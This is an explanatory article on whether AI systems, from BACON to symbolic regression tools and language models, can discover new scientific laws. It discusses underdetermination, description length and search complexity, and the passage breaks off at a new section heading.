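# Can AI systems formulate new scientific generalisations?

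## What is a scientific generalisation, and when is it new?

A scientific generalisation is a statement that covers cases beyond those anyone has observed. Some generalisations are quantitative, usually equations, and are called laws. Others are rules, stated in words or as conditions. Researchers in artificial intelligence have written programs that look for such statements in data since at least the early 1980s, and more recently they have used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the same task. Whether any of these programs can find a new generalisation depends a good deal on how we define "generalisation" and "new", and people use both words loosely.

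Introductory chemistry courses teach the rule that almost all nitrates dissolve in water. A chemist who has dissolved sodium, potassium and silver nitrate has made three observations. The rule also covers nitrates the chemist has never handled, and a nitrate that did not dissolve would count against it. Rules often have exceptions. Most chlorides also dissolve, but silver chloride does not, so the rule that chlorides dissolve is false if stated without its exceptions.

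### Boyle's law

The standard quantitative example is Boyle's law, which is also unusually well documented. In 1662 the natural philosopher Robert Boyle, in *A Defence of the Doctrine*, described a glass tube bent into a J, with the short leg sealed. Mercury in the bend trapped a parcel of air in the short leg. Boyle and a helper poured more mercury into the long leg, a little at a time, and noted how high it stood whenever the trapped air had shrunk to another mark on a paper scale. (The tube was too tall for a room, so they worked on a staircase, one of them pouring at the top and the other reading at the bottom.) Boyle then added the pressure of the atmosphere, about 29 inches of mercury, to get the total pressure on the air. When the air took up half its original space, the pressure had roughly doubled. In modern notation

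P × V = k

where P is the pressure, V is the volume, and k is a number that stays the same as long as the temperature and the amount of gas do.

ChemTeam's *Robert Boyle and His Data*, a page for chemistry students, reproduces all twenty-five rows of Boyle's table. Here are five of them in decimals, with the product worked out.

| Volume (spaces on the scale) | Pressure measured (inches of mercury) | Pressure expected under the law | Measured pressure × volume |
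| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 29.13 | 29.13 | 1,398 |
| 36 | 39.31 | 38.88 | 1,415 |
| 24 | 58.81 | 58.25 | 1,412 |
| 15 | 93.06 | 93.20 | 1,396 |
| 12 | 117.56 | 116.50 | 1,411 |

If the law and the measurements were both perfect, every number in the last column would be the same. Over the full table, they range from 1,396 to 1,415. Scatter that comes from the measuring rather than from the thing under study is called observational noise. In a companion experiment on expanded air, Boyle traced one discrepancy to about a sixteenth of an inch of extra air that had got into the pipe, probably as bubbles from the mercury. He attributed other small variations to the difficulty of the work and perhaps to unevenness in the glass. He wrote that he "dare determine nothing resolutely" about whether the law held exactly. His caution was justified, because real gases depart from the law at high pressures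 and low temperatures, which nobody in the seventeenth century could produce.

### Predictions, curves, laws and theories

Boyle's numbers help to separate four things that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction for a single case. With k at about 1,408, the average over his table, air squeezed into 10 spaces should be at a pressure of about 141 inches of mercury. A system can produce enormous numbers of accurate predictions like this without anyone being able to find a general statement in them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for working out the folded shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids, is an obvious example. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's public database contains more than two hundred million predicted structures, none of which is a law of folding.

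A curve fitted to a data set goes further, since it gives a value for every volume in the range, but it may be good only within that range. Suppose someone hides the lower half of Boyle's table, from 23 spaces down to 12, and fits a parabola to the thirteen rows that remain. The parabola passes within two-thirds of an inch of every visible point. At 12 spaces it gives 86.6 inches, where Boyle measured 117.6. The form P = k/V, with k set from the same thirteen rows, gives 117.5. The hidden rows here are held-out data, meaning observations that an examiner keeps from the system while it searches and uses afterwards to test its proposal. (Endlessly many other curves would fit the visible rows about as well, so something besides the data has to favour one of them.)

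A law has to cover more than a curve that fits the data from one tube. The value 1,408 is specific to Boyle's parcel of air and his paper scale, and more air in the tube would have given a different number. The form of the law, that pressure times volume stays constant at a constant temperature, carries over to other parcels, tubes and gases. So a law has to specify which quantities may vary and which must stay fixed. A program that returned only the fitted number would have missed the general relation between pressure and volume.

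None of this explains why air behaves as it does. Boyle thought of air as something like a heap of small springs. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that a fluid of motionless particles would obey the law if they repelled one another with a force inversely proportional to their distance. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli derived the same law from particles in motion, and later physicists built the modern theory of gases on his picture. Newton's mechanism was wrong for real gases, but that did not make the law less accurate. A machine could likewise find a correct law with a mistaken theory or none at all. Scientists would still have work to do because, as Kohli points out, they want to understand as well as predict.

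### Proposing and justifying

Boyle wrote that he got the hypothesis from Richard Towneley, who had read his earlier book and told him of a proportion between the air's expansion and its loss of "spring", or pressure. Until then, he said, he had not reduced his own trials on expanding air to any definite hypothesis. Boyle supplied the measurements. His one-page manuscript from October 1661, *An Experimentall Account of the Compression of Aire Made by Mr Boyle*, already has a column for the results expected under the hypothesis.

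Twentieth-century philosophers turned this division of labour into a doctrine. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, traces the usual terms, "context of discovery" and "context of justification", to Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* of 1938. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Reichenbach used them to distinguish the actual development of theories from their rational reconstruction, which is roughly the difference between the path a scientist took and the orderly argument that others can check. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, made the distinction sharper. He argued that how an idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology, and that there is no logical method of having new ideas. Logic applies once the idea exists, when scientists deduce predictions from it and compare them with experiment. No number of white swans proves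 that all swans are white, so for Popper a theory that passes its tests has only provisional support, while a false prediction counts as a refutation.

Many philosophers have since come to think that Popper gave up too early on analysing how hypotheses are proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes attempts from the late 1950s onwards to treat proposing hypotheses as reasoning that one can analyse and improve, including computer programs that search data for regularities by rules of thumb. But defenders of these methods agreed that following them does not guarantee a correct hypothesis. The distinction therefore still applies to machines, since a program can propose a law that is false. Verification means establishing that a proposal is true, by proof, new observation or experiment. The word "discovery" tends to blur proposal and verification, because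 it can mean either having the idea or the whole process up to and including the tests.

### The systems that do the proposing

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. After training, it can write answers, computer code or formulas on request. The texts it learned from are its training data. For large commercial models, these include much of the public web and a great deal of scientific writing, so such a model has been trained on many statements of Boyle's law before anyone gives it a table of pressures.

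An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, running code or experiments and reading the results before choosing the next step. Kohli describes a system of several agents, Google's AI co-scientist, launched in 2025, which draws on existing literature to generate hypotheses and experimental protocols for goals that people set. When a system answers in prose, there may be no formula to compare the answer with, so researchers often use a large language model (LLM) judge. An LLM judge scores another model's answer, usually against a written rubric, and can make mistakes.

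### Three senses of "new"

Finding a generalisation that people already know is rediscovery. A program that extracts P × V = k from Boyle's table today has rediscovered Boyle's law. Human scientists also make rediscoveries. Edme Mariotte reached the same law independently in 1679, seventeen years after Boyle published it.

Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological from historical creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). An idea is psychologically creative if it is valuable and new to whoever has it, and historically creative if, in addition, nobody has had it before. She classes programs that draw centuries-old scientific generalisations as aiming only at psychological creativity. In her essay *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would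 call the girl imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea before her. She hesitates, however, over a case where an adult has been discussing related ideas with the girl and has mentioned one or more of the key ideas.

That hesitation applies to language models in nearly every case, because the training data may have supplied the key ideas or the entire answer. So we need three senses of "new" instead of two, each judged on different evidence: new to the system, absent from its training data, and new to science.

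A generalisation is new to the system if the system worked it out instead of retrieving it. Researchers can test this by removing the data, or altering them so that the formula no longer fits. If the model still returns the same formula, it was recalling it. The question is easier to settle for an older equation-finding program, since anyone with the code can list what its programmers put in.

To test a system on a law that was absent from its training data, an examiner can use a result that scientists first wrote down after the model's training ended, search the training texts where the developer allows it, or make up a law that has never been in print. A search for a formula can miss a law that is written in another form. Boyle, for example, wrote that air at about twice the density "obtains a spring twice as strong", which states P × V = k in words. A statement is new to the system if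 it is absent from the training data, the request and any source the system could look up. A statement that was in the training data can also be new to the system, because models retain only part of that data and might work out afresh something they did not retain.

To find out whether a generalisation is new to science, people have to search the literature and consult specialists who know it, rather than examine the AI system. Boden qualifies historical novelty with the phrase "so far as we know". The qualification is needed because one forgotten paper can overturn a claim to priority, and no search can quite prove that no such paper exists. The historical record also does not always show a clear first discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Thomas Kuhn's example of oxygen, where Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier each did part of the work between 1774 and 1777 and no single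 act was the discovery. A law that an examiner invents for a simulated world may be absent from all training data, but finding it adds nothing to science because it is not about nature.

Some results that Kohli reports for AlphaEvolve show how a result can be new in one sense but not in another. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and automatic evaluators score them. The better programs can then serve as starting points for the next round. On more than fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best-known solution in 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. These were solutions to particular problems, not laws drawn from observations. The improvements were new to science, as far as anyone knows. The matches were rediscoveries, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the system worked them out or had absorbed them in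 training.

A generalisation can also be new in any of these senses and still be false. A system that combines variables at random will soon write an equation that no one has written before, but the equation will almost certainly be worthless. The question about AI systems therefore has four parts: whether a system can use a set of observations to propose a law or rule that applies beyond them, whether it worked the proposal out or recalled it, whether the proposal survives verification, and whether anyone had proposed it before.

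## What does a machine need before data can suggest a law?

Boyle's table left room for endlessly many curves, and three invented observations are enough to show why. Suppose that y is 1 when x is 1, 4 when x is 2, and 9 when x is 3. The formula y = x² fits all three exactly. So does

y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at every observed x. At x = 4 the square law gives 16 and the cubic gives 22. Multiplying the added term by some other number produces more formulas that fit, and with the right multiplier the prediction at x = 4 can be anything at all. A fourth observation would rule out all but one of these formulas, but then a term with one more bracket, (x − 4), starts the trouble again. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

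The same thing happened with a well-known discovery program. BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looks for combinations of variables that stay constant. Its first version rediscovered Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun (D) is proportional to the square of its orbital period (P). The designers gave it three made-up planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that these numbers also satisfy

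P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

For a planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. For Mercury, a real planet at 0.387 of the Earth's distance, the quadratic gives a year of slightly less than zero. Heeffer calls the quadratic simpler, and suspects that BACON missed it because the designers had set up its rules to find Kepler's law. Whether the quadratic is simpler is debatable, since it has three fitted constants and Kepler's law has one, but data from the three planets are not enough to choose between the formulas.

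In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that rules stated in words have the same problem. He called an object "grue" if someone observes it before a fixed time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

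Whether "grue" seems contrived depends on the language one starts from. In English, its definition has to mention a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t, and otherwise green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The cubic is similar to "grue", since it agrees with x² at every point observed so far and departs from it elsewhere.

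### What the programmer has to supply

Observations alone are therefore never enough to determine a law. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) describes discovery as a search that starts from data, background knowledge and a space of candidate statements. In practice a program needs at least five things, and people usually supply most of them.

A machine needs variables before it can find a law in data. Boyle's table has columns for pressure and volume but not for the weather or the width of the tube, so a program that reads it starts with variables that Boyle had already chosen.

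The machine also needs a space of possible statements. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) defines this space for symbolic regression, which means searching for a formula rather than only for the numbers in a given formula. The programmer chooses primitives, which are operations such as + and ×, variables, and perhaps constants. The space consists of every formula that can be built from them. For example, a program that predicts pressure from volume using only volume, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication can build only polynomials. No polynomial exactly matches Boyle's law, P = k/V, but the program can express the law if the programmer adds division.

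A program needs an inductive bias to do more than repeat the three observations. This bias is whatever makes it favour one generalisation over others that fit equally well. Sometimes the programmer builds it in deliberately, for example by penalising long formulas. Sometimes it is a side effect, as when a program tries short formulas first and stops at the first one that fits. A language model gets a bias from its training data, and tends to write formulas like those that scientists publish.

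A machine also needs a way to search for laws, which Langley says requires a starting point, operations that make new candidates out of old ones, a way to score them, and a rule for when to stop. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly as they get longer. With four arithmetic operators, two variables and one constant, there are about 75 trillion ways to write a formula in which variables and constants appear ten times in all, though many of these are the same formula written differently.

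Finally, something has to decide what to observe next. Measuring y again at x = 2 cannot distinguish the square law from the cubic, because both give 4. At x = 2.5 they differ by 0.375, which a crude instrument might miss, but at x = 10 they give 100 and 604. Langley notes that varying one factor at a time makes sense early in a field's history, while researchers in mature sciences more often design experiments to tell rival models apart. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, but they can choose where to point the telescope. A program given a fixed table of data can neither design experiments nor choose its observations.

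### Minimum description length

The best-developed way of stating a preference precisely is the minimum description length criterion. It treats a law as a way of compressing data. Given data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the length, in bits, of the hypothesis written in some agreed code. L(D given H) is the number of further bits needed to reconstruct the data exactly from the hypothesis. In practice, these bits record the errors in the hypothesis's predictions. A more complicated formula usually makes L(H) larger and L(D given H) smaller, and the criterion can weigh one against the other because both are measured in bits.

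To apply this to the two curves, suppose we use a code with sixteen symbols: x, four arithmetic operators, ten digits and a stop mark. Each symbol then takes 4 bits. We write each operator before the two things it combines, so we don't need brackets. x² is "× x x" and a stop mark, or 16 bits. The cubic takes fifteen symbols and a stop mark, or 64 bits. Rearranging it would save a few symbols but wouldn't change the ranking. Numbers in the data take 4 bits a digit, ignoring the marks between them. The table also includes the option of listing every value of y without a law.

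| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D given H) for the three observations | Total | L(D given H) for x = 1 to 10, if y = x² throughout | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = x² | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 64 | 0 | 64 | 68 | 132 |
| No law, list the values | 0 | 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 |

Both curves fit the three observations perfectly, so their description lengths differ only in L(H), which is 48 bits shorter for the square law. A plain list of the observations is shorter than either, so three points are too few to justify any law in this code. By ten points, the list has grown to 72 bits, while the square law still takes 16. If the later observations had followed the cubic instead, the corrections to x² (6 at x = 4, 24 at x = 5, 60 at x = 6 and so on) would have cancelled the square law's 48-bit advantage by x = 9.

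Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, give the same criterion in terms of probability. A closed-form law is one that can be written as a finite formula in named variables. For such a formula m, they define the description length as

−ln p(D given m) − ln p(m)

where p(D given m) is the probability of the data if the formula is true and p(m) is the formula's prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone looks at the data. The formula with the shortest total description is then also the most probable one. Every fitted constant adds about half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, so constants are not free either.

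Read this way, 48 bits are odds of about 280 trillion to one in favour of the square law. These odds come entirely from the code, not from the three observations. If we replace the digit 7, which neither formula uses, with a symbol q that means "square this number and add the product of the number less 1, less 2 and less 3", the cubic becomes "q x" and a stop. That takes 12 bits against 16 for x², so the criterion now picks the cubic, which is the same problem as grue.

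A translator between two general-purpose programming languages has a fixed length, so switching languages can change the length of a description by at most that much, however much data there is. The choice of language therefore stops mattering with plenty of data, though with only three points it can decide the result. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues handle the choice by setting their prior so that each operation appears about as often as it does in a collection of equations people have written. Their method therefore favours formulas that follow the habits of earlier scientists. They also note that no prior can treat all formulas equally, so any method of this kind has to favour some before it sees data.

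### How hard the search can be

Even with a clear criterion, finding the best formula may take too long. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P equals NP, which most specialists doubt, no program can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

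The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a symbolic regression problem. In the puzzle, called unbounded subset sum, one is given a list of whole numbers and a target, and must decide whether some of the numbers, each used as often as one likes, add up to the target. With 6, 9 and 20, one can make 44 (four sixes and a twenty) but not 43. The equivalent regression problem has a data set with one observation, in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44. Formulas may use only addition and must fit perfectly. Any formula that meets these conditions, such as x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃, is a solution to the puzzle. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Virgolin and Pissis show that the result still holds if the formulas may include arbitrary constants.

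The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses a data set with one row and one operation, which is nothing like Boyle's table. It leaves open whether the laws scientists care about are hard to find. The puzzle becomes difficult only when the numbers have many digits, since for small numbers a computer can tabulate the totals it can reach. Virgolin and Pissis also define the best formula as the one with the smallest error on the existing data, with no penalty for complexity and no test on new cases. By that standard, the cubic and x² are equally good answers to the three-point problem. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) criticises the puzzle-based proof as limited and reaches the same conclusion with another proof, which represents the space of expressions as a network.

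This has a modest effect in practice. Virgolin and Pissis observe that existing programs either search by rules of thumb, with no guarantee of finding the best formula, or guarantee finding the best one among a much smaller set of formulas.

### When the data are too noisy

More computing does not help if the data are not enough to identify the law. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested this by choosing formulas in two variables, calculating their values at random points, and adding random errors. They used a program called the Bayesian machine scientist to look for formulas with shorter descriptions than the true one. If the program finds one, the true formula cannot be learned from those data, because nothing in them favours it over the formula with the shorter description.

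One of the formulas was used to generate 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. When the typical error was below about 0.6, the true formula had the shortest description. Above that, a different formula had the shortest description for some data sets, and above 2 this happened for nearly all of them. Past about 3, the program mostly returned trivial formulas, such as "y is a constant".

The trade-off in the description length explains this. A true formula takes more bits to state than a constant, and it makes up for them by predicting better. As the noise grows, the improvement in prediction shrinks relative to the errors that remain under any formula, until it no longer covers the extra length. For large data sets, the noise at which a constant overtakes the true formula is roughly

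s ≈ √( σ²N / (2Δ + (c − 1) ln N) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors, σ² is the variance of the true law over the range observed, and N is the number of observations. Δ is how much longer the true formula is than a constant (in nats, units of about 1.44 bits), and c is the number of fitted constants in the true formula. For a law with σ² = 1, Δ = 10 and one fitted constant, the limit on s is about 2.2 with 100 observations and about 4.5 with 400. This is an upper bound, since some third formula may beat the true one at a smaller s.

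The claim that no method can recover the formula applies to a given amount of data, because with enough observations the true formula can be learned at any finite level of noise. The result also assumes that the true law has a closed form, that the errors are random, unbiased and normally distributed, and that the searcher has only the data and a prior over formulas. A physicist may also know that energy must be conserved. Boyle's measurements differed from his law by little more than 1 per cent, so noise of this kind hardly hindered him.

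Errors in real data can be systematic. Heeffer examined Ptolemy's second-century table of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one medium to another. For light going from air into water at angles of incidence from 10 to 80 degrees, in steps of 10, Ptolemy gave angles of refraction of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. Each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before, so a quadratic fits the table perfectly. The correct law, which involves the sines of the angles, departs noticeably from the table at large angles of incidence. Heeffer attributes the pattern to ancient astronomers' custom of building tables with steadily shrinking increments. A program that relied on this table would choose the quadratic, and more tables made the same way would only strengthen the case for it.

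Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also found that when noise was well above the limit, the selected formula's predictions were about as good as possible, because the noise was much larger than any difference between formulas. Its predictions were worse when noise was close to the limit. A program with the wrong law can therefore predict about as well as possible.

### Who chose the variables?

Both limits take the variables as given, and some critics think this leaves out the hard part. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, argued that much work in artificial intelligence starts from descriptions prepared by hand, and so skips the process of making sense of a situation. BACON was one of their main examples. They accused its designers of "20-20 hindsight", in a passage that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*. Kepler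 had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON was given two columns of numbers that people already knew to be the right ones. *Effective Equations in complex systems* (2019) adds that Kepler's choice of distance and period rested on his belief in mathematical harmonies and on Copernicus's theory, which was still controversial.

Other details support the charge. BACON.4 rediscovered the law of refraction from a table of sines rather than angles. Heeffer quotes its designers as saying "we simply told the system to examine the sines". They added that a later version reached the sine by itself, but that version was given the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, whose ratio is the sine. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) notes that when BACON.4 worked on chemical laws, including Boyle's law, the designers had left out irrelevant variables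 and all measurement noise. In *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, Epstein makes the strong general claim that discovery becomes nearly effortless with the right representation.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, extend the objection to AI Feynman, a more recent symbolic regression program. To recover Newton's law of gravitation, the program started from a table with the force, the masses and positions of two bodies, and the gravitational constant. Newton had to think of the constant himself and decide that no other variables mattered. Battleday and Gershman call solving a well-posed problem the "easy problem" of science and formulating it the "hard problem". Newer systems built on language models have the same limitation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch with real, checkable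 novelty, but finds that they still depend on a person to formulate the problem and supply a quick way of scoring answers.

BACON's designers have a reply, but it concedes a fair amount. They never thought finding laws in data was the whole of science, and in their 1987 book, which Heeffer quotes, they guessed that it might take up 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. Langley points out that BACON also discovered intrinsic properties, such as the refractive index, rather than only rearranging its columns. The refraction table named water and oil but had no column for how strongly each one bends light. BACON found that the ratio of the sines was always 0.75 for water and 0.68 for oil, and could treat that ratio as a new property of the substance. Later systems have gone further in forming their own variables. Langley also argues that human scientists rarely start from nothing, because people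 usually classify things before they find laws about them. He wants programs to pass results from one stage to the next in the same way. He accepts that, for now, developers encode the inputs to suit each program, and he leaves problem formulation out of his survey of what such systems can do.

Chalmers and colleagues argued that perceiving a situation and reasoning about it cannot be separated, even in principle, so they rejected the idea that a separate "representation module" could prepare the data for a program like BACON. Kepler's work on refraction gives them some support. Heeffer lists eleven relations that Kepler tried between lines in a diagram of a light ray entering water. Each time one failed, Kepler went back to the diagram. All eleven were wrong, although the diagram contained pairs of lines whose ratio does stay constant. But Heeffer also describes a computer model that generates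 all of Kepler's candidates from one general hypothesis about such ratios. This suggests that choosing variables can itself be a search, at least once someone has drawn the diagram.

If finding a new representation is a search, the system needs a way to score the results. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving a system credit for a new representation when it improves prediction on held-out data, compresses the data better, or carries over to other cases. Minimum description length can also score a representation, if L(H), the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, includes the definition of each new variable. On accurate measurements of light entering many different substances, the sine would soon save more bits than its definition takes up, but on Ptolemy's table it would not.

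## How do equation-finding programs search for laws?

BACON finds constant combinations of variables using three rules, which Langley and Zytkow describe in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (1988). If two quantities rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every observation, it proposes that the quantity always has that value. BACON treats each new ratio or product as another column of measurements, so it can apply the rules to these too.

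### BACON and Kepler's third law

The rules work on real planets as well as on the designers' made-up ones. The table gives distances (D) in astronomical units (AU) and periods (P) in years. One AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
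| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so BACON first calculates D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P². The values are now 1, 1.000 and 1.001, and BACON proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law. (Wolfram (2019), in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*, lists more exact figures, such as 1.52366 AU and 1.88085 years for Mars. Jupiter's value is slightly high partly because the planet has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which Kepler's law ignores.)

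Someone has to decide how much a quantity can vary and still count as "nearly constant". Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and counted a quantity as constant if every value lay within a chosen percentage of the average. If BACON had data only for the Earth and Mars and a tolerance of 11 per cent, it would accept D/P as constant and stop there, because the two values, 1 and 0.810, are both within 10.5 per cent of their average. With a very tight tolerance, ordinary measurement error would keep it from accepting any law.

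People find the same problem fairly hard. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using search rules similar to BACON's.

A later version, BACON.4, handles more variables by changing one at a time. Langley and Zytkow illustrate this with Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two substances are mixed. BACON.4 first varies only the second substance's starting temperature, T₂, and finds that the final temperature is aT₂ + b. It repeats the experiment with other values of the first substance's starting temperature, T₁, and finds that a does not change while b is proportional to T₁. It then varies the masses and the substances, each time looking for laws relating the constants found at the previous level, and reaches the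 whole law after six levels.

The method needs a measurement for every combination of values. Three variables with three values each take 27 measurements, and ten variables would take 59,049. Langley and Zytkow also point out that BACON cannot adapt its experiments to what it has found and does little to work out where a law stops holding. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, tests a law at increasingly extreme values until the law fails, then narrows down the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. For 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and 5 kg of mercury, it found that the law held only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 degrees. Beyond those limits, the water in the mixture would freeze or boil.

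### Evolving formulas

BACON's rules can produce only certain forms of law. Genetic programming, the most common method of symbolic regression, starts from a population of random formulas and improves them by trial and error. The program stores each formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips.

Suppose the population includes D × D and √D + 0.5 as formulas for a planet's period. For the Earth, Mars and Jupiter, the first gives 1, 2.32 and 27.1 years, and the second gives 1.5, 1.73 and 2.78. Neither fits well, but the program can swap a branch of one tree for a branch of another, which is called crossover. Replacing the second D in the first formula with √D gives D × √D, which is Kepler's law again and gives periods of 1, 1.88 and 11.87 years. The program also makes random changes to single formulas, called mutations. Most of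 the new formulas are worse than their parents, so the program scores them all against the data, favours the better ones and repeats the process many thousands of times.

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this method to search motion-tracking data from real oscillators and pendulums for quantities that stay constant as the apparatus moves, such as its energy. Many formulas are constant for uninteresting reasons. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore checked whether each formula implied the right relation between changes in the variables, such as how much a pendulum's speed changes when its angle changes slightly. Their program found an energy law for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), whose motion is chaotic. The search took 30 to 40 hours, or 7 to 8 if it started with pieces of formulas from simpler systems.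 The program found energy laws when the researchers gave it angles and speeds, and equations of motion when they added accelerations.

PySR, a free program by Miles Cranmer, is now the usual standard of comparison. It evolves several populations of formulas side by side and moves some formulas between them. It also simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a numerical optimiser. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity. The user can choose one directly or apply a rule that selects the point where a little more complexity brings a large drop in error.

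The user chooses the size of the search as well as the variables and operations. Problems with more variables usually need a larger search. In a study of water waves, *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), PySR ran 35 rounds with 12 populations of 24 formulas on a smaller version of the problem, and 150 rounds with 20 populations of 40 on a larger one. Noise in the data is also a problem, because a longer formula can reduce the error by fitting the noise. If an important variable is missing from the table, PySR can only approximate its effect from the other variables.

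Miller and Banerjee compared PySR with their rebuilt BACON on 27 noisy data points from the gas law. BACON's formula was about ten times more accurate against the noise-free values. On Ohm's law, PySR found the right form only when there was no noise. PySR did better on larger, noisier data sets. The scoring was lenient for both programs. BACON got credit if any of its settings led to the law, and PySR got credit if the law appeared anywhere in its list of formulas, but someone who did not already know the law would not know which setting or formula to pick.

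### Choosing terms from a list

SINDy, which stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, does not evolve formulas at all. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced it in 2016 for systems that change over time. The user writes a list of terms that might appear in the law, such as x, y, x², xy and sin x. SINDy assumes that the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of these terms:

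dx/dt = c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + c₄xy + …

The program finds the weights c₁, c₂ and so on by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. It then sets all the small weights to zero and fits the remaining ones again, repeating these two steps until no more weights drop out. The remaining terms usually form a short equation.

One of the original tests of SINDy was the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere. There are 56 products of three variables up to the fifth degree (counting the constant term), so the three equations have 168 possible weights. Only seven of them should be non-zero. SINDy can find these quickly because least squares is a routine calculation. But the list of terms grows fast as variables are added, and ten variables would give 3,003 terms for each equation.

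SINDy works only if the right terms are on the list. If the law contains sin(ωt) with an unknown frequency ω, SINDy can find the sine's weight but not ω. The threshold below which a weight counts as small also matters, and *LLM-ODE* (2026) tried SINDy with every combination in a table of settings.

Noise is a particular problem because SINDy needs rates of change, which researchers often have to calculate from measurements. Suppose each reading of a position has a typical error of 0.01 and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart. Subtracting one reading from the next and dividing by the time between them gives a speed with a typical error of about 1.4 units per second. Smoothing the readings reduces this error, but it can also remove real changes. The method also cannot make up for a missing variable. If a researcher records only one of the three Lorenz variables, its current value does not determine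 its rate of change, so no list of terms in that variable will work.

### Splitting the problem into parts

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, tries to break one hard search into several easy ones. One example is Newton's law of gravitation, where the table described earlier has nine inputs, including three coordinates for each of the two bodies.

AI Feynman first uses the units of the inputs. A formula for a force must have units of force, which limits how the inputs can combine. The program forms ratios that have no units, such as one mass divided by the other, and this reduces nine inputs to six.

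Next the program trains a neural network on the table to estimate the force for values that are not there. It uses these estimates to look for symmetries. If adding the same amount to two coordinates does not change the force, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace two. The program finds two such pairs, which leaves four variables. It then finds that the function is a product of two factors, one depending only on the ratio of the masses. It can solve the factors separately by fitting one polynomial to the first and another to the reciprocal of the second.

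AI Feynman found all 100 formulas in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Eureqa, a commercial program based on Schmidt and Lipson's work, found 71. The conditions were favourable because each data table contained exactly the right variables, with their units, and no noise. When the data contained random errors of 1 per cent, AI Feynman found a little under half of the formulas. Its neural network has to be accurate enough to reveal a symmetry, and noise makes that harder. The method also helps little with formulas that have no symmetries and do not split into parts.

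### Fitting a neural network first

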